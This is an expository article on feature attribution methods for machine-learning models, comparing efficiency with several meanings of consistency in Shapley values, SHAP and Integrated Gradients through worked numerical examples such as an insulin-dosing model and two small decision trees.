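# Efficiency or consistency: which to prioritise in feature attributions when there is no ground truth

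## What a feature attribution is and why there is no correct answer to check it against

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that explains one output of a machine-learning model. The model takes in features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results, and returns a number, such as a risk score or a dose. The attribution gives each feature a positive or negative number for how much it contributed to that output. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studies fraud-review software that shows analysts these numbers as a bar chart next to the model's score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a medical example in which a network predicts a condition from a scan and the attribution shows the doctor which part of the image led to the prediction.

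Such explanations are local. They concern one output for one input, and leave aside which features matter across a whole dataset.

### Removing features

A natural way to find out what a feature contributes is to remove it and see what changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 existing methods that work this way, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. They call the results removal-based explanations and liken the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike except for a single circumstance. Three choices define such a method: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure (such as its prediction or its error), and how to summarise the measurements as one number per feature.

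The observations form what game theorists call a value function. For any set S of features, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are kept. A feature's marginal contribution to S is the change in v when that feature is added to S. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, so three features give eight values and thirty give more than a billion. For a fixed input, a removal-based explanation is based only on these values.

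*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who treats a diabetic patient with the help of an AI system. The patient has three positive test signals, A, B and C. The system recommends 4 units of insulin, and the explanation gives A, B and C weights of 1, 1 and 2. The example does not specify most of the value function, so the following outputs are invented to fit it. Here, "removed" means that the patient does not have the signal.

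| Signals kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of insulin, v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Signal C alone is worth 2 units. Signals A and B are each worth nothing alone, but together they bring the recommendation to 3.

### The Shapley value and efficiency

The task is now to turn eight numbers into three. The most popular answer is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Features take the place of the players, and the model's output takes the place of the payoff. As Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the procedure, one adds the features one at a time in a random order, credits each with its marginal contribution on arrival, and averages over all orders. Three signals can arrive in six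 orders:

| Order of arrival | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

The same calculation as a formula, for feature i, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

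where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For signal A it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S is B alone or C alone, and 1/3 when S is B and C together. That gives 0/3 + 3/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 1, as in the table.

The three values add up to 4, the dose that the doctor wanted explained. This is no accident of the numbers. In every order, each step starts from the output at which the previous step ended, so the contributions in each row must total v(all features) minus v(no features), and their averages must do the same. That property is efficiency:

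φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(all features) − v(no features)

This requirement has three names. "Efficiency" comes from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, calls it "local accuracy" and requires the output to equal a base value plus the sum of the attributions. The base value is the model's average prediction when none of the features are known. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "completeness" and require the attributions to sum to the difference between the output for the input being explained and the output for a neutral reference input, the baseline. All three express the same requirement but differ in what they use for v(no features).

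The doctor now asks what would happen if the patient had only A and B. The first explanation gives A and B a weight of 1 each, which suggests an output of about 2 units, but the model's output is 3. A new Shapley calculation for this patient uses only the sets without C. If A is added first, it contributes 0 and B contributes 3. If B is added first, the numbers swap, so each signal gets 1.5. Both explanations are efficient, and neither contains an arithmetic mistake. The weights change because A's contribution depends on which signals are already present. A adds 3 units when only B is present, but 1 unit when only C is. Zhang and colleagues worry that such shifts will make the doctor lose confidence in the explanations. They call the missing property consistency, a word that other authors use in other senses.

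### Why there is no ground truth

To know which of the two explanations of A and B is right, we would need ground truth, meaning the correct attribution, known without relying on any attribution method. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, observe that no oracle supplies it in real situations. This matters because attribution methods often disagree. When Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to a single prediction of diabetes by a neural network, the patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis according to SHAP, but in favour of it according to Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cites an experiment with six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction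 was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the features.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) points out that "ground truth" could mean the features that bring about the outcome in the world or the features that drive the model's output. The attribution methods discussed here try to identify the features that drive the model's output, even when the model has picked up a spurious pattern. Anyone with access to the model can compute its output for any input, but there is no agreed rule for turning all those outputs into one number per feature.

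When a model is additive and the baseline is fixed, each feature has one clear contribution. Suppose the insulin model added 1 unit for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, whatever else the patient had. Every order of arrival would then give the same contributions, removing C would leave 2 units, and the doctor's guess would be correct. More generally, if the model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and feature i has the baseline value rᵢ, its contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Lundberg and Lee derive this result for SHAP, assuming that the features are independent and using each feature's average as its baseline.

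According to Rawal and colleagues, evaluators commonly take a linear model's coefficients w as the ground truth. But the coefficients are the same for every patient, so a benchmark built on them favours giving every patient the same explanation, which defeats the purpose of a local method.

#### Joint effects

The insulin model is not additive because it contains interactions, where the effect of several features together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, explain how game theorists measure these. Each set of features has a "dividend", which is its output minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. In the example, C on its own has a dividend of 2, the pair A and B has 3, A and C have 1, and B and C have 1. These add up to 7, but the full output is 4, so the dividend of all three signals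 together is −3.

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the features in its set. A receives half of 3, half of 1 and a third of −3, which makes 1. The model outputs 3 units when A and B are both present and C is absent, and 0 when either one is alone. Nothing in the model determines how much of that 3 belongs to A, so splitting it equally is a choice, though an appealing one.

Other splits also satisfy efficiency. Il Idrissi and colleagues recall that any weighting of the orders of arrival, equal or not, produces attributions that add up to the total. If we count only the two orders in which C comes last, A and B each get 1.5 and C gets 1. The total is still 4, but C is now the least important signal instead of the most important.

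Two established methods can disagree in the same way on a function as simple as min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. Take the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero for both, so there is 1 unit of output to explain. The Shapley value switches each feature from its baseline to its actual value in one step. The output rises only when the second feature is switched, so that feature gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/2. Integrated Gradients moves both features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. Along that line x₁ is always the smaller number, so x₁ gets the whole unit and x₂ gets nothing. Both methods are efficient. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective". For the function (x₁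 + x₂)³, with the input 5 and 1 and the same baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi report attributions of 180 and 36 from Integrated Gradients and 170 and 46 from the Shapley value.

#### What "removed" means

So far the value function has been a given. In practice someone has to construct it, because most models cannot run with an input missing. Covert and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to do so, including blurring part of an image, filling the gap with a generative model, and training a separate model for every set of features. Three others are at the centre of the debate about Shapley values:

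- **A baseline value.** The removed feature takes a fixed reference value, such as zero or a grey pixel.
- **An average over the data.** The removed features take values from other cases in the dataset, whatever the kept features happen to be, and v(S) is the average output. The standard SHAP software does this by default.
- **A conditional average.** The average covers only cases that match the input on the features in S. This is how Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP.

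The two kinds of average agree when the features are independent of each other, which real features seldom are. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show what follows with a model that simply returns its first feature, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. The model never uses x₂. For the input x₁ = x₂ = 1, their two calculations, and a third with a baseline of zero, come out as follows:

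| "Removed" means | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to a baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the data | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional average | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three rows use the same Shapley formula, model and input, and all three attributions are efficient. Under the conditional average, x₂ gets credit because knowing x₂ reveals x₁.

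Researchers disagree about whether a feature that the model ignores should get credit. Janzing and colleagues argue that it should not. In their view, the inputs cause the output, so removing one is an intervention on the model, and the plain average over the data describes that intervention correctly. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor checking a model for fairness could see credit going to an ignored feature and wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. In their linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features played no part, but the conditional average still gave them non-zero attributions.

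Other researchers favour giving features credit for indirect influence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes both positions and finds a serious problem with each. The conditional average requires another model of how the features are related, while the plain average runs the model on combinations of feature values unlike anything in its training data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither average is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

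Performance tests have not shown any one method to be best either. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues computed eight versions of the Shapley value for the same models, and none scored best on every measure. The version with a baseline of zero did best when the researchers deleted the top-ranked features and measured how much certainty the model lost. A version that averages over cases with particular model outputs did best when they added features back, but its attributions were also the most sensitive to small changes in the input.

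#### Building or testing for an answer

Researchers can try to create ground truth. One benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues uses artificial silhouettes of birds, made up of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. They design the data so that a bird with a part missing is still a familiar input to the model, which deals with much of the trouble over removal. Joint effects remain, and the benchmark handles them by defining the true importance of a part as the drop in output when that part alone is removed. In the insulin example, this definition gives each signal 4 − 3 = 1. The three numbers add up to 3 of the 4 units, and the Shapley value of 2 for signal C would count as an error. A method that scores well on such a benchmark agrees with its definition of importance, which someone who cares about efficiency has no reason to accept.

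Indirect tests are also hard to interpret. If we alter the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, the model's score may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, properties that an attribution ought to have whatever the model, and much of the field has argued in those terms since.

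One view prioritises attributions that add up to the output they explain, even if the explanation must change when a feature is removed. Another prioritises a single explanation that holds across removals, even if its attributions no longer add up to the output. A third drops the requirement that attributions add up but keeps monotonicity, which means that a feature's attribution must not fall when a change in the model raises that feature's marginal contributions or leaves them equal.

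## What "consistency" means, and which meaning conflicts with efficiency

Zhang and colleagues criticise SHAP for lacking "consistency", by which they mean consistency across removals. Lundberg and Lee recommend SHAP partly because it has "consistency", by which they mean monotonicity. Both are right about SHAP. Other authors use "consistency", or the near-synonym "stability", for properties that involve retraining, similar inputs or a rule from game theory.

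### The same explanation across removals

Zhang and colleagues treat an explanation as a function g that imitates the model. Researchers call such a function a surrogate. For an attribution method, the surrogate starts from the output with no features and adds the attribution of each feature that is present:

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the features i in S

Under this definition, a method is consistent with respect to a model if it returns the same g for every input. In a removal-based explanation, the inputs are the 2ⁿ possible sets of kept features, so a single list of attributions must apply to all of them.

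The Shapley value does not meet this condition on the insulin model, where the weights of A and B change when C is removed. A consistent method has to settle on one set of weights. Suppose it keeps 1, 1 and 2 throughout:

| Signals kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of fixed weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

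The fixed weights reproduce five of the eight outputs, and no other choice of weights reproduces all eight. The model returns 0 for A alone and for B alone, so both weights would have to be 0, but g would then give 0 for the pair, where the model returns 3.

Zhang and colleagues call g efficient at an input if it matches the model's output there. The fixed weights are efficient for the patient with all three signals, which is all Lundberg and Lee require of an explanation of this patient. The conflict appears when the explanation must also be efficient for every patient with fewer signals, as SHAP's explanation is when the doctor reruns it without C. A single list of weights can meet this requirement only if the model has no interactions. Zhang and colleagues prove this result more generally, including for surrogates more complex than a sum.

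Consistency across removals is easy to achieve on its own. A surrogate g that returns 0 for every set is perfectly consistent but useless, so Zhang and colleagues also measure how far g's outputs are from the model's.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity compares two models on the same input. Let v be the value function of the new model and w that of the old one. If feature i's marginal contributions all rise or stay equal, so that

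v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every set S without i

then its attribution must not fall: φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w).

Young (1982) introduced the idea as strong monotonicity in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*. It strengthens an earlier condition, under which no player's share may fall when the whole group's payoff rises and nothing else changes. In the published version, *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, Young (1985) recommended the property for problems such as cost sharing, where the underlying game can change.

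Suppose an update to the insulin model adds 1 unit whenever signal A is present. A's marginal contribution rises by 1 in every set, so its Shapley value goes from 1 to 2, while B stays at 1 and C at 2. The three values add up to 5, which is the new recommendation for the full patient.

The same holds for any model. The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions with fixed positive weights, so it cannot fall if none of them falls. It is also efficient, so monotonicity and efficiency are compatible. But monotonicity does not guarantee consistency across removals. In the updated model, removing C changes the attributions of A and B from 2 and 1 to 2.5 and 1.5.

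#### The fever and cough trees

The best-known argument for monotonicity comes from Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They compare two small decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Both trees predict the risk of a disease from two symptoms:

| | Neither symptom | Fever only | Cough only | Both | Average |
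|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Second tree | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 25 |

The second tree adds 10 points for a cough and otherwise gives the same predictions, so it relies more on cough. The first tree splits on fever and then on cough, while the second splits on cough first because cough has become the more informative symptom.

Popular software packages measured a feature's importance by its "gain", the amount by which questions about that feature reduce the prediction error. Suppose there are four patients, one for each combination of fever and cough, whose true risks equal the predictions. In the first tree, the question about fever cuts the total squared error from 4,800 to 3,200, and the questions about cough remove the rest, so cough accounts for 67% of the gain. In the second tree, the question about cough comes first and cuts the error from 5,700 to 3,200,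 and fever accounts for the remaining 3,200. Cough's share drops to 44%, although the second tree relies on cough more than the first does.

Gain describes a whole dataset. For single predictions there was a similar technique, the Saabas method, which follows a patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction when the tree asks about it. For a patient with both symptoms, the attributions are:

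| | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas, first tree | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Saabas, second tree | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Shapley, first tree | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Shapley, second tree | 30 | 35 | 65 |

Every row is efficient, since the totals equal 80 − 20 and 90 − 25. Cough's marginal contribution rises from 20 to 25 when fever is unknown and from 40 to 45 when fever is known. Its Shapley value therefore rises by 5, but its Saabas value falls by 15, so efficiency alone does not guarantee monotonicity.

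Lundberg and colleagues say such a failure "strikes at the heart" of attribution because it prevents meaningful comparisons between features. In the second tree, the Saabas method scores fever higher than cough, although cough matters more. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) repeats the argument and adds that the Saabas method gives much less credit to features near the top of the tree when a model's output depends on several conditions all being true, even though all the features matter equally.

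Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. This supports the Shapley value's equal treatment of the two symptoms, but it did not test monotonicity, because the participants saw only one tree.

#### Young's theorem

Young proved that the Shapley value is the only method that is efficient, monotone and symmetric. Symmetry means that two features that contribute equally to every set get equal attributions. Unlike Shapley's original argument, Young's proof does not rely on additivity (the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate attributions) or on a rule that a feature that contributes nothing gets nothing.

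His 1982 proof covers only games in which two non-overlapping groups together always produce at least the sum of what they produce separately. The insulin model doesn't meet that condition, because C gives 2 units and A and B together give 3, but all three give only 4. If we allow all value functions, a simpler version of his argument works, using the dividends of joint effects, the pieces into which any value function can be divided.

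1. **Only a feature's own marginal contributions count.** If these are identical in two models, monotonicity applies in both directions, so the feature's attribution must be identical too.
2. **A feature that never changes the output gets 0.** In a model whose output is always 0, symmetry makes all attributions equal and efficiency makes them add up to 0, so each is 0. A feature that contributes nothing in some other model has the same marginal contributions as it would have here, and by step 1 it also gets 0.
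3. **A single joint effect splits equally.** Suppose only one set of features has a dividend. Features outside the set contribute nothing and get 0. Those inside are interchangeable, so they share the dividend equally.
4. **Several joint effects reduce to fewer.** To find a feature's attribution, delete the dividends of all sets that do not contain it. Its marginal contributions stay the same, so its attribution does too, and the simpler model that remains has already been solved. This fails only for features that belong to every set with a dividend. But those features are interchangeable, so they share equally whatever the others leave, and efficiency fixes that amount.

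For example, let v(1) = 2, v(2) = 0 and v(1, 2) = 5, with v = 0 when neither feature is present. Feature 1 has a dividend of 2 on its own, and the pair has a dividend of 3. Feature 2's attribution is found by deleting feature 1's own dividend, which leaves the pair's 3. Feature 2 gets half of that, 1.5, and feature 1 gets the remaining 3.5 of the total 5. The Shapley formula gives the same numbers.

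Steps 2 to 4 all depend on efficiency. Without it, monotonicity and symmetry leave room for many methods, including the family known as semivalues.

#### The correction to SHAP's uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee adapted Young's theorem to machine learning. They state that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, monotonicity and "missingness", which means that a feature already absent from the input gets 0. They left out symmetry because they believed it followed from monotonicity, but van Batenburg (2025) disproved this with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

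Take a model with two features, where v(none) = 0, v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(1, 2) = 3. Remove the features in a fixed order, feature 1 before feature 2, and credit each with the resulting drop in output:

- Feature 1 gets v(1, 2) − v(2) = 3 − 1 = 2.
- Feature 2 gets v(2) − v(none) = 1 − 0 = 1.

The attributions add up to 3, and in any model the drops add up to the difference between v(all features) and v(no features). The rule is also monotone, because each attribution is a single marginal contribution, which cannot fall if all of the feature's marginal contributions rise or stay equal. With any missing feature assigned 0, the rule has all three properties in Lundberg and Lee's theorem. Yet the Shapley value would give each of the two features 1.5, because they are interchangeable.

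According to van Batenburg, the error lies in a step where Lundberg and Lee swap two features in an inequality, which is valid only if symmetry already holds. His corrected theorem adds symmetry as a fourth property. It also applies symmetry and monotonicity only to features present in the input, because otherwise a missing feature's attribution could have to be both 0 and equal to that of a present feature. He also corrects the printed formula, which gives attributions that total 1 for an output of 2 in an example with three features, one of them missing.

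People who use SHAP don't need to recalculate anything, but the corrected theorem supports a narrower claim. Efficiency and monotonicity allow any fixed weighting of the orders in which features arrive, including the one that counts only the orders with C last and so makes C the least important insulin signal. Symmetry is the reason to prefer equal weights. The uncorrected theorem still appears in Pollard and Wray's *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) and in Sarpong and Commey.

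Even the corrected theorem takes the value function as given. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) note in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that methods can satisfy the same supposedly unique set of axioms and still contradict each other in practice.

On the fever and cough trees, the Saabas method fails because its order changes with the tree. Lundberg and colleagues blame its use of a single order, but van Batenburg's rule also uses a single order and is monotone. If fever had come first in both calculations, cough's attribution would have risen from 40 to 45.

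Monotonicity alone also doesn't make scores comparable between features, since a monotone rule can give scores of 2 and 1 to two features that make identical contributions. Adding symmetry makes the scores comparable. Suppose feature i adds at least as much as feature j to every set that contains neither, and consider a copy of the model in which the two features swap roles. Feature i's marginal contributions are at least as large in the original as in the copy, so by monotonicity its attribution is at least as large in the original. By symmetry, i's attribution in the copy equals j's in the original. Feature i therefore scores at least as high as feature j in the original model.

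### Stability

Retraining stability means that attributions keep their order when someone trains the model again with another random seed or another sample of data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that SHAP rankings are unstable in this sense in 68% of 77 public datasets, and traces the problem to correlated features. (The "complete" rankings of its title are rankings that include every feature, which has nothing to do with completeness as another name for efficiency.)

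In an extreme case from Janzing and colleagues, the model is f = x₁ and its two features are always equal in the data. Another training run could produce f = x₂ instead, with identical predictions on all the data. If removing a feature means averaging over the data, the attributions then change from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0.5, but with a conditional average they stay the same. All of these attributions are efficient, so efficiency does not rule out stability under retraining, though experiments could still show that efficient methods are less stable in practice.

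Attributions can also vary without any retraining, because many explainers rely on random sampling. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) studies this by running each explainer 50 times on the same input. Calculating the Shapley value exactly avoids this variation.

Consistency can also mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. The terms overlap here too. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, uses "explanation consistency" for a whole set of quality criteria, one of which is called stability. Efficient methods can differ in how similarly they explain similar inputs. For example, take the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero. When the input moves from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1), Integrated Gradients shifts the entire unit of credit from x₁ to x₂, while the Shapley value gives each feature 0.5 both times.

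Efficiency conflicts with keeping attributions stable under small input changes if the model's output jumps. Suppose a small change in one test result moves a risk score from 0 to 1 while the baseline output stays at 0. Efficient attributions must add up to 0 before the change and 1 after it, so at least one of them has to jump too. The outputs of decision trees often jump like this because the trees compare features with sharp thresholds.

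### The reduced-game property

Game theorists had their own notion of consistency long before SHAP. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, asked what happens when some players take their payoffs and leave. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, gives the definition. If the players in R leave, the "reduced game" assigns each group S of the remaining players the value

v(S ∪ R) − Σ φⱼ(S ∪ R), summed over the players j in R

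where φⱼ(S ∪ R) is j's payoff in the game played by S and R alone. A method is consistent if the remaining players get the same payoffs in the reduced game as in the original.

Removing C from the insulin model leaves a reduced game between A and B. In the game with only A and C, the two signals produce 3 units and C's Shapley value is 2.5, so A alone is worth 0.5 in the reduced game. B alone is also worth 0.5. All three signals produce 4 units and C's Shapley value is 2, so A and B together are worth 2. The Shapley values in the reduced game are therefore 1 for A and 1 for B, the same as in the full game. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the Shapley value is the only method that has this property and also divides the surplus equally in every two-player game.

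The doctor who removes C gets 1.5 and 1.5 instead, because the patient never had C. In the reduced game, by contrast, C contributes to the output and is then credited with its share.

### How each meaning relates to efficiency

| Meaning | What changes | What the property requires | Conflict with efficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across removals | The set of features kept | The same explaining function | Yes, if the attributions must add up for every set and the model has interactions |
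| Monotonicity | The model | No fall in a feature's attribution when its marginal contributions rise or stay equal | No; the Shapley value has both |
| Retraining stability | The random seed or training sample | The same order of attributions | Not in principle; the effect in practice is an empirical matter |
| Stability when rerun | The explainer's random samples | Nearly the same attributions | No; exact calculation removes the variation |
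| Similar explanations for similar inputs | The input, slightly | Similar attributions | Only where the model's output jumps |
| Reduced-game property | Some players leave with their payoffs | The same payoffs for the rest | No; the Shapley value has both |

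## The case for efficiency

### From missing ground truth to an axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because experiments on attribution methods are hard to interpret. One test uses pictures in which people have drawn a box around the object, and measures how much of the attribution falls inside the box. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients attributed part of the prediction to the leaf. The score is the same whether the network used the leaf as a clue or the method made a mistake, so a good method can score badly.

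A proof about the method avoids this problem because it holds for every input and every model of the relevant kind. The argument for efficiency then runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a model with interactions, and no test isolates the errors of the attribution method.
2. Even so, any correct attribution must meet certain conditions, and we can prove whether a method meets them.
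3. An attribution divides the difference between v(all features) and v(no features) among the features. If the parts do not add up to the difference, the attribution has left something out or counted something twice.
4. A method that is not efficient therefore gives a wrong answer for at least one model, and we can know this without knowing the right answer.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Sundararajan and Najmi defend it by treating efficiency as part of how we frame the attribution problem, in which we want to apportion the entire difference. Additive models also support it, because they are the one case where the correct contributions are clear, and those contributions add up to the difference. But someone who wants attributions for another purpose, such as predicting what happens when features are removed, can reject the premise.

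Gradient-based attributions can fail to credit an input that changed the output. Suppose a network has only one input, x, and its output equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1. Raising x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the output is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and x gets no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to defend sensitivity, a weaker axiom than efficiency, which requires only that x get some credit. Efficiency implies sensitivity and also requires the credit to equal 1.

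Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that such axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if a method is efficient and gives nothing to features the model ignores, then for any model that uses a single feature, it must give that feature the whole difference. They propose building attributions up from very simple functions instead. In their introductory example with two features, each feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other feature. For the model f = x₁, with both features between 0 and 1, feature 1 scores x₁, but feature 2, which the model ignores, always scores ½. Subtracting the model's average output of ½ from both scores gives x₁ − ½ and 0, which is an efficient attribution relative to that average, so the restriction looks like a strength in this case.

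The argument shows that efficiency is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls axioms of this kind meaningful sanity checks that do not define correctness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that methods satisfying efficiency and one other common axiom can be no more useful than random guessing on some tasks.

### The accounting argument

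Efficiency also lets people read each attribution as a share of the output. The insulin attributions of 1, 1 and 2 are in units of insulin because they add up to a dose of 4 units. If the method doubled every attribution, giving 2, 2 and 4, it would still be symmetric and monotone, and it would still give 0 to a signal that never changed the dose. Of these properties, only efficiency fixes the scale, because it requires the attributions to add up to the dose.

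Sundararajan and colleagues consider efficiency clearly desirable when a model's score is used as a number, for example to set insurance premiums from people's credit records. The argument is weaker for an image classifier whose users look only at the top label.

A fixed scale also makes attributions easier to compare. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, published seven years before SHAP, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) described efficient contributions as "implicitly normalized", which makes them easier to compare across cases and models. In one of their examples, a model gives a woman travelling third class on the Titanic a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Her sex raises the prediction, while her class and her being an adult lower it. If the contributions are in percentage points and add up to the difference of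 35, her sex must therefore contribute more than 35 points.

#### Nothing left over

Štrumbelj and Kononenko also show how easily a method can lose track of the total. Suppose a model computes "x₁ OR x₂", which is 1 if at least one of the two values is 1. Both values are 1, so the output is 1. If we knew neither value and considered 0 and 1 equally likely, we would expect an output of ¾, which leaves ¼ to explain. Knowing either value is enough to be certain of the output. Three ways of assigning credit give:

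| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total (should be ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when only this value is removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in output when only this value is known | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ⅛ | ⅛ | ¼ |

The general explanation methods available at the time were based on the first rule, which makes both values look irrelevant even though together they determine the answer. The second rule counts the same ¼ twice. Adding up the column is enough to reveal the problem in both cases.

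Because efficient attributions account for the whole output, users can also treat them as shares of it. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. The only other features were single atoms, so they must account for the remaining 57%.

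Shares of this kind depend on how we define the features. In the insulin example, A and B together receive 2 of the 4 units. If we treat them as one signal, it adds 3 units when it arrives first and 2 when it arrives after C, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The shares add up to 4 in both cases, but the amount credited to A and B differs.

A shared unit also does not give each number a meaning of its own. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that the size of a Shapley value does not correspond to any tangible property, such as a feature's effect within the model. In the first fever and cough tree, cough gets 30 points, but learning that the patient has a cough raises the predicted risk by either 20 or 40 points.

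#### Checking the sum

Anyone can check efficiency by adding up the attributions, and for some methods this catches real errors. Integrated Gradients requires an integral, which software approximates by computing the gradient at points between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check the sum and add more points if it is off. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with the input (5, 1), the attributions should add up to 216. Ten points give a total of about 249, and a hundred give about 219.

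The check only detects errors that change the total, so it would not catch a bug that swapped the attributions of two features. For some methods, the check is uninformative. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on a sample of feature sets. As Sarpong and Commey explain, it imposes the correct total as a constraint, so its attributions add up even when the sample is poor.

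### Efficiency as the essential axiom

Under the heading "Efficiency is all you need", Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that efficiency is the critical axiom for explaining models and that the other axioms provide little justification. This is a stronger position than most supporters of the Shapley value take.

Supporters of efficiency divide explanation into three steps. The first is to choose a quantity to explain. This is often the model's output, but *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) explains the width of a prediction interval, which shows how uncertain a prediction is. The second is to choose a value function that equals this quantity when all features are present. The third is to choose a rule that summarises the function's 2ⁿ values, one for each subset of features, as n numbers, one for each feature. The Shapley axioms apply only to the third step, and no summary can correct a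 badly chosen value function. Supporters value efficiency because it connects the final numbers to the quantity chosen in the first step. They suggest that SHAP became popular more because it decomposes a prediction than because of how it averages.

If efficiency is the essential requirement, the Shapley value is one of many options. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of efficient rules.

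**The Weber family** consists of all methods that assign a probability to each order of arrival and credit each feature with its average marginal contribution, weighted by those probabilities. Equal probabilities give the Shapley value. Every order gives the same total, so any weighted average does too.

Methods in the **Harsanyi family** divide up dividends, the separate effects of each set of features. For each set, we choose non-negative shares for its members that add up to 1. Equal shares give the Shapley value. The dividends add up to the total by definition. In the insulin example, they are 2 for C, 3 for A and B together, 1 for A and C together, 1 for B and C together, and −3 for all three, which add up to 4. Each dividend goes entirely to the members of its set, so the attributions also add up to 4.

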